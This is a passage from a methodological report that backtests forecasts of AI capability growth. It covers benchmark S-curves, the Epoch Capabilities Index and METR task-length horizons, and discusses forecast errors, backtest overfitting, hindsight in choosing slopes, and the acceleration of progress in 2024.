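This is another S-curve in x, with slope ec, so the two-step route has the same shape as the one-step route but estimates the slope from different data. Suppose the Elo rating of record-setting models rises by 100 points a year, and every 100 points add 1.2 to the log-odds of a benchmark score. If a record-setter scores 50% today, its successor a year from now would score 77%. The two-step route estimates the yearly Elo gain from record-setters and the effect of Elo on the score from all models. The one-step route estimates the whole slope from record-setters' scores on that one benchmark, and the first ten models may include only three or four record-setters. Pimpale and colleagues also thought that a metric might smooth out the peculiarities of single benchmarks.

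Over the whole dataset, straight lines predicting PC-1 or Elo from date or compute fitted the frontier models closely, with an R² (the share of variation a line accounts for) of at least 0.91. This is weak evidence that the trends are straight, because values on a frontier can only go up, and a straight line can fit a rising curve well. For example, the series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at every step. A straight line through it has an R² of 0.92, but it predicts 9.5 for the next value instead of 16.

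### The results

In the expanding-window test, each of the four groups has nine or ten models. The forecasts for the second group use the nine or ten models in the first, the forecasts for the third use about 19, and the forecasts for the fourth use about 28. With three forecast origins and six benchmarks, each route has up to 18 sets of errors to average.

Pimpale and colleagues first tested the capability metrics alone. They assumed the forecaster already knows a new model's PC-1, Elo, compute or release date, fitted an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from that metric, and measured the error on all the models in each test group.

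| Known about the new model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so predictions from PC-1 missed by 6.8 percentage points and predictions from the release date missed by 14.6. PC-1 had an advantage because it came from each new model's own scores on the other five benchmarks, which the same evaluators had measured in the same way. Elo did almost as well without that advantage. The release date does badly on this test because companies keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and models released on the same date get the same prediction.

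In the full test, the forecaster knows only a model's release date or compute, and has to forecast the metric as well. Pimpale and colleagues counted errors only on frontier models in this test, because they wanted to forecast the best model at each date and the fitted lines describe record-setting models, not the small models released alongside them.

| Route | From compute | From release date |
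|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best route went from date to PC-1 to score. Dates predicted scores better than compute on both two-step routes, although compute was slightly better on the direct one. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that a release date roughly reflects improvements in both the size of training runs and the quality of training methods, whereas compute leaves out the methods. The route from compute through Elo was worse than using compute alone. Any error in a forecast rating carries over to the score. With the invented slope of 1.2 per 100 Elo points, a rating that is 50 points too high would raise a 50% forecast by 15 percentage points, but a 90% forecast by only 4.

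An RMSE of 0.082 means that the winning route typically missed by about 8 percentage points. If its errors followed a bell curve around zero, two-thirds of outcomes would fall within 8 points of the forecast, and about one in twenty would be more than 16 points away. The same error covers more time where scores rise more slowly. The invented curve at the start of this report rises by 45 points a year at its steepest, so 8 points there is about two months of progress. At scores of 10% or 90%, the curve rises by 16 points a year, so 8 points is about six months.

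The averages don't show whether the forecasts were usually too high or too low, or which benchmarks were hardest to forecast. Pimpale and colleagues chart the errors by period for MMLU-PRO and chart the full results for the capability metrics in an appendix, but they print no numbers for either. An average error of 8 points could mean misses of 8 on every benchmark, or misses of 3 on some and 15 on others, and a safety team concerned with one skill would need to know which.

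### Short windows and missing outcomes

Pimpale and colleagues also ignore any period that contains no frontier models for a benchmark. But progress has stalled in such a period, so a rising trend line would be too high. Suppose Models E and F in the invented table had scored 18% and 19%, below the 20% that D had already reached. The S-curve would still have predicted 38% and 60%, which is 20 and 41 points too high. Neither model would count as frontier, so the test would show no error. Reporting the number of dropped periods, or adding a second test that compared the forecast with the record standing at each date, would fix this.

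The naïve forecast can do well in the two-month test windows. Even where the invented curve is steepest, it would fall behind by at most 7.5 points, which is less than the winning route's average error. Neither results table includes a naïve forecast, so the test ranks the six routes but doesn't show that any of them beats one. In the longer windows, the trend would probably beat the naïve forecast.

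Short windows also hide the errors that matter most for planning. An error in the slope does little damage at first and then grows with the lead time. If a fitted slope is too steep by 0.3 in log-odds per year, a forecast of 50% is off by about 1 point after two months, 7 points after eleven months and 15 points after two years. Pimpale and colleagues used their method for lead times like these, in forecasts that ran from February 2025 to early 2027. They came out 6 points too high for SWE-Bench Verified in January 2026, going by the end-of-2025 score in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

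Extrapolation can also fail within a single training recipe. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted a one-step S-curve to a model's HellaSwag scores from its first 80,000 training steps. The curve fitted those scores well, but at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training, it was 11 points too high. That is about the size of the average errors on the one-step routes, even though the recipe here did not change between companies or years. The paper's own method first extrapolates a smoother substitute for the score, much as the two-step routes do, and its curves reached the later measurement on both tasks shown.

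Pimpale and colleagues accept much of this in their 2025 backtest, warning that errors on frontier models are probably noisy because there are so few of these models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a shorter account of the same research published by Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where three of the four researchers work, they say the small number of frontier models should make readers very uncertain about the forecasts. They think the two-step approach helps in part, because it predicts the capability metric separately.

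They also worry about reasoning models. Nearly all the models in their fits improved through more pretraining, so some of the authors expected their forecasts to be too low. The backtest can't show whether they were right, because a method that predicts well across the releases of one period may not do so when the way models are trained changes. The backtest also tested the routes on downloadable models and mostly on question-and-answer tests, while the forecasts were for the strongest models of any kind on tasks that take an agent many steps.

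### Choosing the best of six

When a researcher tries several methods on the same data and reports the error of the best one, that error usually understates the method's error on new data, because the method won partly by luck. Financial researchers call the extreme version *backtest overfitting*. Someone who tries enough trading rules on old prices will find one that would have made large profits, even if none of them works.

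Suppose all six routes are equally good, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher scores every route on twelve independent outcomes. The six RMSEs will differ by chance, and on average the lowest will be 7.3 points and the highest 12.4. If the researcher picks the route with the lowest RMSE, its RMSE on twelve new outcomes will average about 10, the same as for the other routes. Scoring the routes on 50 outcomes instead of twelve would raise the average lowest RMSE to 8.7.

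Five of the six routes in the real test had errors between 8.2 and 12.5 points, which is close to the spread that luck alone produces in the example. The order of those five is therefore weak evidence about which is better, and the 1.3-point gap between going through PC-1 and going through Elo is even weaker evidence. The route from compute through Elo had an error of 19.7 points, well outside that range, which is a reason to avoid it.

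The example assumes independent outcomes, but real outcomes are correlated. A model that does unexpectedly well on MMLU-PRO probably also does well on GPQA, so a dozen errors may contain much less information than a dozen independent ones, and chance has a larger effect. But routes that share an input are tested on many of the same models, so a surprising release worsens all their forecasts together and the differences between them shrink. The two published tables don't show which effect is stronger.

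Pimpale and colleagues partly avoided this problem because they did not use the best-performing route. Undisclosed training compute ruled out three routes. They also ruled out PC-1, which needs scores on a common set of benchmarks that not every frontier model has, whereas almost all have an Elo rating. Of the remaining two, the direct route from the date and the one through Elo, they chose Elo, calling it a sufficiently good choice. The better of two equally good routes would average 8.7 points in the example, so the 9.5 points they measured is still somewhat too favorable, but less so than if they had picked from all six.

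Besides the six routes, the researchers chose the S-shape, the frontier rule, the ceiling of 100%, the adjustment to compute and the number of groups, and they could have chosen differently. If a researcher settles any of these after seeing the errors, more methods have been tried than the table shows.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasting systems built on language models over several separate periods, each with a new origin date. Changing only which outcomes count isn't enough, because one large event can decide all the forecasts made from the same origin. The expanding window has three origins, but Pimpale and colleagues average over all of them before comparing the routes, so they use the same data to choose the best route and to measure its error. They could have chosen a route on the first two test groups and reported its error on the last. That would have given a fair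 estimate, though one based on very few frontier models.

### Elo ratings from a single snapshot

Pimpale and colleagues list only one undated Elo rating per model, so the early forecasts seem to have used ratings that later votes had already revised. Recomputing PC-1 at each forecast origin kept later data out of that metric but not out of the Elo ratings.

Drift in the ratings may have a limited effect on the forecast, because only changes in the models' relative spacing matter. If every rating rises by 50 points as the pool of rivals changes, the fitted line and the S-curve both shift by 50 points, and the forecast scores stay the same. If all the gaps between models widen by the same factor, the line becomes steeper and the S-curve shallower, which also leaves the scores unchanged. Relative spacing does change, because a newly released model has few votes and an uncertain rating, and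 because voters' tastes can change.

Later votes would usually make an old rating more accurate, so the errors of 8.0 and 9.5 points for Elo are probably somewhat lower than a forecaster at the time could have achieved. The size of the difference can't be determined from the published test, but someone could measure it by repeating the test with archived Arena rankings.

The benchmark scores have a similar problem. The second leaderboard dates from 2024, so older models were evaluated on the six tests after their release. This made the scores comparable, but a forecaster at an early forecast origin could not have had them. The choice of 38 models also depended on which had attracted enough interest to get an Elo rating.

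### A larger test on the same benchmarks

Most work on AI trends in 2026 still doesn't test forecasts against later models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, for example, fits models with more free parameters than METR's trend line but postpones comparing forecasts until more data are available.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did test theirs, on the same six benchmarks and with far more models. They took about 5,000 existing results and added more than 2,000 of their own. Their input was pretraining compute, not the release date. For each amount of compute, they estimated how well the best models score after developers have tuned them, using the curve

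q = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

where z is the logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor and L is the height of the rise above it.

Zhang and colleagues placed the curve so that 98% of models at each level of compute should score below it. They did not use the record-holders because a single odd result can be far above the rest. One tuned version of a Llama model with a billion parameters scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. They don't try to establish why, but mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked test questions as possible causes of such spikes. The frontier rule is vulnerable to these results because a spurious 83% would count as the record and exclude every later model that scored less from both the fit and the test. The risk is small with 38 well-known models, but it grows with the size of the dataset.

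The test used four periods: everything up to June 2024 and each of the three quarters from then to March 2025. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next, so the outcomes came within three months of the end of the fitting period. They used only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so the test never extrapolated to larger models.

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-PRO and MUSR, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. But the share can't exceed 100%, so even a useless curve set at a perfect score for every model would be only 2 points off. The paper therefore also reports the pinball loss, a penalty that grows with a model's distance from the curve and is much heavier for models above it. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve's loss in the following period was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored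 compute, so including compute helped somewhat. None of these figures is in percentage points of benchmark score, so they can't be compared with the earlier test's RMSE of 8 points.

MATH Lvl 5 was the main exception, and IFEval was a milder one. In the first of the three tests, too many new models scored above the curve on both benchmarks. Developers had found ways to improve models' mathematics without more pretraining compute, which a curve based only on compute can't account for.

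Zhang and colleagues report errors for the next period only, but they also estimated how far scores moved between 2022 and 2026, the span of their data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the fitted top score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-PRO, one of the four stable benchmarks. These figures are rough because they come from the two ends of a fitted curve. Even so, they suggest that a forecast that accounts for a model's size but not its release date can hold from one quarter to the next and still be 37 points off on MMLU-PRO over a few years.

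Zhang and colleagues also compared the curves with about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. The best scores mostly stayed below the curves. The exceptions were again on MATH Lvl 5, where models with a lot of compute had passed the old limit while smaller ones mostly had not. A limit that still holds after a year is useful to a developer who wants to know the best score a given budget allows. But it doesn't predict how close the next model will come, and it may have held only because it was too high.

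They also looked at closed models, which are usually the strongest, using public data on those whose compute is known. GPQA scores rose with compute, but scores on MATH Lvl 5 and on practice versions of the AIME competition did not visibly improve. Compute is therefore little help in predicting the best model's mathematics performance, even when the developer has published it.

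## Replaying the trend in a combined capability index

Replaying a trend over a year or more requires a measure that keeps rising after individual benchmarks saturate. Ho and colleagues built one by placing models and benchmarks on a shared scale.

### One scale from 38 benchmarks

Each model m gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark b gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

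score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped function from earlier sections. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and α sets how fast scores rise around that point. Release dates and training compute play no part in the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 2.

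| Model's capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 98% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 27% |

Going from 2 to 2.5 on the combined scale adds about 1 point on the easy test and 15 on the hard one, so the scale keeps rising after the easy test has saturated. Models scored on both tests link them, so the fit can compare an early model with a recent one even if they have no test in common. Ho and colleagues liken this to chess, where puzzles can be rated on the same scale as players.

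The fit used 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another. The fit had to estimate 253 parameters, so it had about five scores for each.

One number can't fully describe a model, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified than its capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Google's models tended to beat the prediction and several Claude models fell short. Across benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average. A correct forecast of capability can still miss the score on any one test, and the replays below measure only the error in the capability forecast.

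### The replay from September 2024

Among models that set a record at release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). The estimate doesn't depend much on the mix of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted 100 times, each time dropping a random share of the benchmarks. The median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

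Their replay from September 2024 gave a forecast that was slightly too low. They chart the gap without giving its size, but their published numbers allow a rough estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with a capability of 1.81, and GPT-5 reached 2.65 in August 2025. At 0.35 units a year, the pace Ho and colleagues measured for the period before April 2024, the forecast for GPT-5 would have been 2.21, which is 0.44 too low. At the full-period pace of 0.55, it would have been 2.43, or 0.22 too low, but a forecaster in 2024 had not yet seen the fast year that raised the average. Both estimates assume that the trend line passes through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, which a fitted line need not do.

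A shortfall of 0.22 to 0.44 units equals five to ten months of progress at the full-period pace. The effect on a test score depends on the test. For example, on a benchmark with a slope of 3 and a forecast score of 50%, GPT-5 would have scored between 66% and 79%. The trend still did much better than a naïve forecast of no change from 1.81, which would have missed by 0.84.

The cutoff date is slightly ambiguous. Ho and colleagues put it at the start of September in one place and in October in another. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September, so it is unclear whether the fit included them. The capability estimates also seem to depend partly on later scores, because Ho and colleagues describe extending the trend line from September 2024, not refitting the whole scale, and 17 of the benchmarks they list came out after that month. A forecaster at the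 time would have had fewer hard tests for separating the best models, so the estimates would have been less certain.

Ho and colleagues' main analysis starts in 2023 because earlier data are sparse. In an appendix, they added about 100 older scores, from as early as 2019, to check whether the starting year affected the result. The trend fell to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46, and the replay's forecast was too low "to an even greater degree". They don't give the size of this miss either. If the difference between the two full-period slopes carried over to the replay, the miss over the eleven months to GPT-5 would grow by about 0.1 unit.

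The choice of starting year matters more over longer lead times. For October 2028, the main fit projects a capability of about 4.4 and the longer fit about 3.8, a difference of more than a year's progress. The two confidence intervals for the slope barely overlap. Each accounts for scatter around its own line but not for the choice of starting year.

### The same method from two origins

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), now computed from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so the paper's trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 index points a year.

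The backtest below uses Epoch's published record scores, but Epoch does not report this calculation. At each of two origins, it draws a straight line through the scores of two record-setting models and extends the line by a little over a year.

| | Origin in June 2024 | Origin in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | GPT-4, March 2023: 125.8 | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 |
| Record at the origin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 130.0 | GPT-5: 150.0 |
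| Slope, points a year | 3.3 | 14.8 |
| Forecast | 134 for August 2025 | 166 for September 2026 |
| Outcome | 150 (GPT-5) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Signed error | −16 | −1 |
| Error of the naïve forecast | −20 | −17 |

Both columns use almost the same method and lead time, but the trend line from June 2024 was barely better than assuming no progress, while the one from August 2025 was nearly exact. The errors differ because the pace changed soon after June 2024 and stayed about the same after August 2025.

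Neither the crudeness of a two-point slope nor Epoch's later re-estimate of the index (GPT-4 is now at 126.2) explains an error of 16 points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the source of the 125.8, gives GPT-4 a 90% interval of 114.6 to 132.7. Even if GPT-4's true score were 114.6, the forecast for August 2025 would be only 144. A least-squares line through all five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a forecast of 131, slightly worse than that of the two-point line.

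The choice of GPT-4 as a starting point matters more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. A line that starts from an unusually strong model will look flat until competitors catch up. A line from Claude 3 Opus, which took the record in February 2024, has a slope of about 11 points a year to June and gives a forecast of 143. But that line rests on less than four months of data, and a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason, based on the scores, to prefer it.

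The good result from the second origin also depends partly on hindsight. It starts from o1-mini because we now know that a faster period began with that model. A forecaster in August 2025 who was still drawing the line from GPT-4 would have had a slope of 10 points a year and a forecast of 161, 6 points too low. To get within a point, the forecaster would have had to decide that the older data no longer applied.

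The index scale also affects how to read these errors. Epoch defines GPT-5 as 150, so the first outcome had to be 150. The scores measure the size of earlier steps relative to the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The first error means that the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about a fifth as large as the next one, although it took slightly longer.

A line fitted to more of the recent records gives much the same answer as the two-point line from August 2025. Epoch AI fitted one to all 13 reasoning models that had set a record by 1 September 2026. For 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, it gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8, which contains the actual score of 167. This was a much easier test, though, because the line extended only three months past the latest record.

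### Evidence that progress sped up in 2024

If the trend changed in 2024, a replay from that year should fail the way these did. Epoch AI tested for a change using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. They compared one straight line through the records with two segments joined at a bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put it on 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

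A line with one bend will always fit at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise a model for extra parameters. The bent line had the lower, and therefore better, score on both (43.6 against 48.8 on AIC, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC). Epoch also drew 2,000 random resamples of the records, and the bent line scored better in 90% of them by AIC and about 80% by BIC. This is fair evidence that the trend changed, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date was March 2023 to August 2024.

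Ho and colleagues had found a bend in the trend in the same month, with the pace rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Their detector counts an acceleration only if the pace at least doubles, and this increase fell just short, at 1.95 times. On simulated data with no acceleration, the detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% when the data were noisy or the period short. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further. The agreement between the two analyses adds little evidence, because both use largely the same benchmark scores.

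The size of the speed-up depends on which period is used as the baseline. Epoch's analysis, which starts in December 2021, gives a pace of 8.3 points a year before the speed-up. A line drawn from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives only 3.3, because GPT-4's early lead makes the following year look flat. The later pace was about 15 points a year, so the rate of progress nearly doubled by the first estimate and more than quadrupled by the second. Forecasters who want to allow for another change of pace therefore have no single figure for the size of the last one.

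### How much reasoning models explain

Ho and colleagues attribute the replay's low forecast to reasoning models. Epoch AI found that record-setting reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while record-setting models without reasoning gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The dates don't quite fit this explanation. The bend in April 2024 came five months before the first reasoning models, and even the end of its 90% range, 19 August, is more than three weeks before them. This may be because the two segments are required to meet. In the 12 weeks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, the record rose by 6.6 points, nearly twice what 15.5 points a year would produce. Two segments joined at a bend can't represent a jump, so the best fit steepens earlier to reach the right height by September.

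Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including a single straight line, a bent line, an exponential and a hyperbola. It used an expanding-window backtest that started from the records up to June 2024 and added one observation at a time. Epoch AI chose the average error over the next six months as the main criterion before comparing the results. On the ECI, the most accurate option was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast. The same option was also the most accurate on an index of mathematics tests and on METR's time horizon.

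This is a better test than a fit to the whole history, but it still gives one curve the benefit of hindsight. In June 2024 no reasoning models had come out, so nobody could have drawn a separate line for them. Epoch added that option in 2026, knowing that it would matter. The comparison is therefore good evidence about which curve describes the past, but weaker evidence about which to use for the next change. Several other curves that bend upwards did almost as well on each measure, and Epoch says that it can't pin down a precise growth rate. Such curves are hard to tell apart over six months but differ greatly over several years, since the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

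Epoch's table also suggests that reasoning was not the whole cause. Among models without reasoning, the record rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 eight months later, or 11 points a year. That is almost four times the pace between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it too starts from the flat period after GPT-4. Fitting a single line through all ten records gives the figure of 6 points a year and hides this speed-up. Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning" is shorthand for several developments that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers were letting models use more compute while answering, and they were relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The later analysis also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model "for simplicity", so its two lines partly separate two periods rather than two kinds of model.

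The speed-up may not extend to every kind of task. Epoch tested a fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning problem and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fitted this index best, though Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change. But the three measures that did show a speed-up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically. Forecasters have less reason to assume the faster pace for tasks that are harder to check, such as giving legal advice.

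How long the faster pace lasts also depends on its cause. If most of the extra speed came from developers rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning from a low base, progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their compute. If they found a lasting improvement in how models learn, progress might not slow. Either cause would have produced the same records from September 2024 to September 2026, so a line fitted to those records can't distinguish them. A slowdown after the next forecast origin would make the line's forecasts too high, just as the speed-up made the forecasts from June 2024 too low.

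## Replaying the trend in task length

METR states its time horizon in minutes of skilled human work, which is easier to interpret than a forecast of 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) gave a slope and a dated prediction, so a backtest can use those instead of guessing what trend a forecaster would have drawn at the time.

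### From task results to minutes

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take about 30 hours. Skilled people did most of the tasks against the clock, and a task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For every model, METR fits a curve to the results:

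p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The model succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is its time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so these families don't dominate the fit.

The odds of success equal (h/t)^β, where h is the model's time horizon and t is the task length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1, on tasks of around 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. Its odds were therefore about even on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task.

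The second step is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizons, plotted against release date:

log₂ h = a + b × date

The horizon doubles each time the left-hand side rises by one unit, so the doubling time is 1/b. For 11 frontier models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249.

Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single horizon. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI models, all the horizons will be too long by a similar factor, which raises the line without changing its slope. The slope also affects forecasts of distant dates more than a single horizon does. The team calculated when the trend, starting from OpenAI's o1, would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would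 delay it by 4.8 years.

### Three slopes from one origin

The same paper also reports doubling times of 191 days for models from 2023 onwards, with the shortest tasks excluded, and 104 days for the 2024 models alone.

Kwa and colleagues took the agreement between the doubling times of 191 and 212 days as support for the long-run trend. They measured the 2023 and 2024 models first, then wrote tasks of a few seconds to place GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the scale. The older models lay near the newer models' line extended backwards, so this was a backtest in reverse. It is good evidence that the average pace since 2023 was close to the average since 2019, but it can't detect a change that began in 2024, because the fit averages that fast year with the slower one before it.

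They noticed the year of faster growth but had much less confidence in a trend based on only six models. They thought the recent speed might be a one-time gain from training models to carry out long sequences of actions. On balance they expected such training to raise the growth rate, but their central forecast kept the 212-day doubling time.

### The forecast against three later models

The table below compares the trend's forecasts with the outcomes for three later models. The forecasts are calculated from figures in the 2025 paper, and METR did not publish them. The outcomes for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the outcome for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a METR research note of March 2026. Errors are in doublings, so −1 means the forecast was half the outcome and −2 means it was a quarter.

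| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| Measured horizon, minutes | 214 | 320 | 719 |
| Forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 212-day doubling | 101 | 144 | 183 |
| Signed error | −1.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Forecast from the trend line, 212-day doubling | 61 | 87 | 110 |
| Signed error | −1.8 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
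| Forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 104-day doubling | 176 | 364 | 592 |
| Signed error | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Signed error of the naïve forecast (59 minutes) | −1.9 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

Forecasts using the headline slope were too low every time, and their error grew with the lead time. At 212 days per doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, task length would have reached 719 minutes around the end of March 2027. Opus 4.6 reached that length in February 2026, nearly 14 months earlier. Even so, the forecast's error was only a little over half the naïve forecast's.

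Starting from the trend line makes the forecast worse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the line. Kwa and colleagues don't give the line's value at that point, but their central date for a 167-hour horizon was late 2029. Counting back from mid-November 2029 at 212 days per doubling puts the line at about 36 minutes when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Using early October or the end of December instead would change that figure by about 5 minutes. By this estimate, the line reaches 61 minutes in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly reached that in February, so the forecast for GPT-5 was barely better than assuming no progress.

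When a model lands above the trend line, a forecaster has to decide whether it is a chance outlier, after which progress will fall back towards the trend, or a sign that the trend has changed. In this case, the trend had changed.

The 104-day slope did far better, with no error larger than 0.3 doublings. This is a success for a slope fitted before any of the three models existed. But a forecaster in March 2025 had three slopes to choose from, which differed by a factor of two, and picking out the 104-day forecast now relies on hindsight. Its three errors also come from a single forecast origin.

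### How firm the measured horizons are

METR's research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that affected every horizon published before 3 March 2026. The fit penalised steep curves, which lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 include the correction, but the 214 and 320 minutes do not. If both fell by the full 20%, the errors in the forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would each shrink to −0.8. METR had also changed its task suite in January 2026, which helped move Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320.

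Opus 4.6 is the hardest of the three to measure because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that are nearly that long, so the data only loosely constrain the fitted curve. In an example from the research note, METR counted every attempt on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real curve is shallower because it has to fit a few failures on these short tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

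Other reasonable choices also shorten the horizon. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public gives 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also tried to correct for errors in the human times, using several curve shapes, and its lowest estimate was 5 hours 9 minutes, still 0.8 doublings above the 183-minute forecast. The trend was almost certainly too low, but at 11 months it could have missed by anywhere from under one doubling to about two.

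The human completion times could also have distorted the apparent speed-up. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports a colleague's concern that most of the longer tasks have estimated times because nobody has timed people doing them. If the estimates are systematically too long, recent models' horizons are overstated and part of the 2025 acceleration is an artefact.

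Estimates disagree more at higher success rates. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at around 15 minutes, but Moss (2026) re-estimated it at 0.8 minutes in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He argued that tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that the hard ones pull down the average chance of success. Kwa replied that METR's fit already reflects this variation because it includes every task of a given length. Moss then withdrew his description of METR's method but not his estimate. A statistician who works with METR reported that his own model gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The 50% horizon is a safer basis for a backtest because Moss's two ways of defining it give the same value.

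### Slopes fitted after the event

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that time horizons doubled every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the 89-day rate gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 212 minutes, two minutes from the measured value. But this was not a real forecast, because METR fitted the 89-day trend in January 2026 to data that included GPT-5's horizon.

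The 89-day slope can be fairly tested only on models released after METR published it. The first in the table is Opus 4.6, released about a week after publication and about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the 89-day slope gives 565 minutes, the 131-day slope 471 and the original 212-day slope 406. All three are below the 719 minutes METR measured, by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 doublings. The steepest slope was again the closest, but one model at such a short lead time is weak evidence. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on the older suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, much wider than the gap between the forecasts.

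Kwa still defends the long-run figure of "one doubling every 6-7 months" and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon (167 hours) by 2030. The slope describes 2019 to early 2025 well, but it underpredicted growth in the following months. Kwa's own article notes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, whereas a 212-day doubling time gives a factor of 2.4. The prediction for 2030 can't be tested yet. For the horizon to reach 167 hours only in late 2029, it would have to double about once a year from Opus 4.6 onwards. That could happen if, for example, developers run short of compute, but the date would then be right because growth had been first faster and then slower than the trend.

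### Exponential or faster

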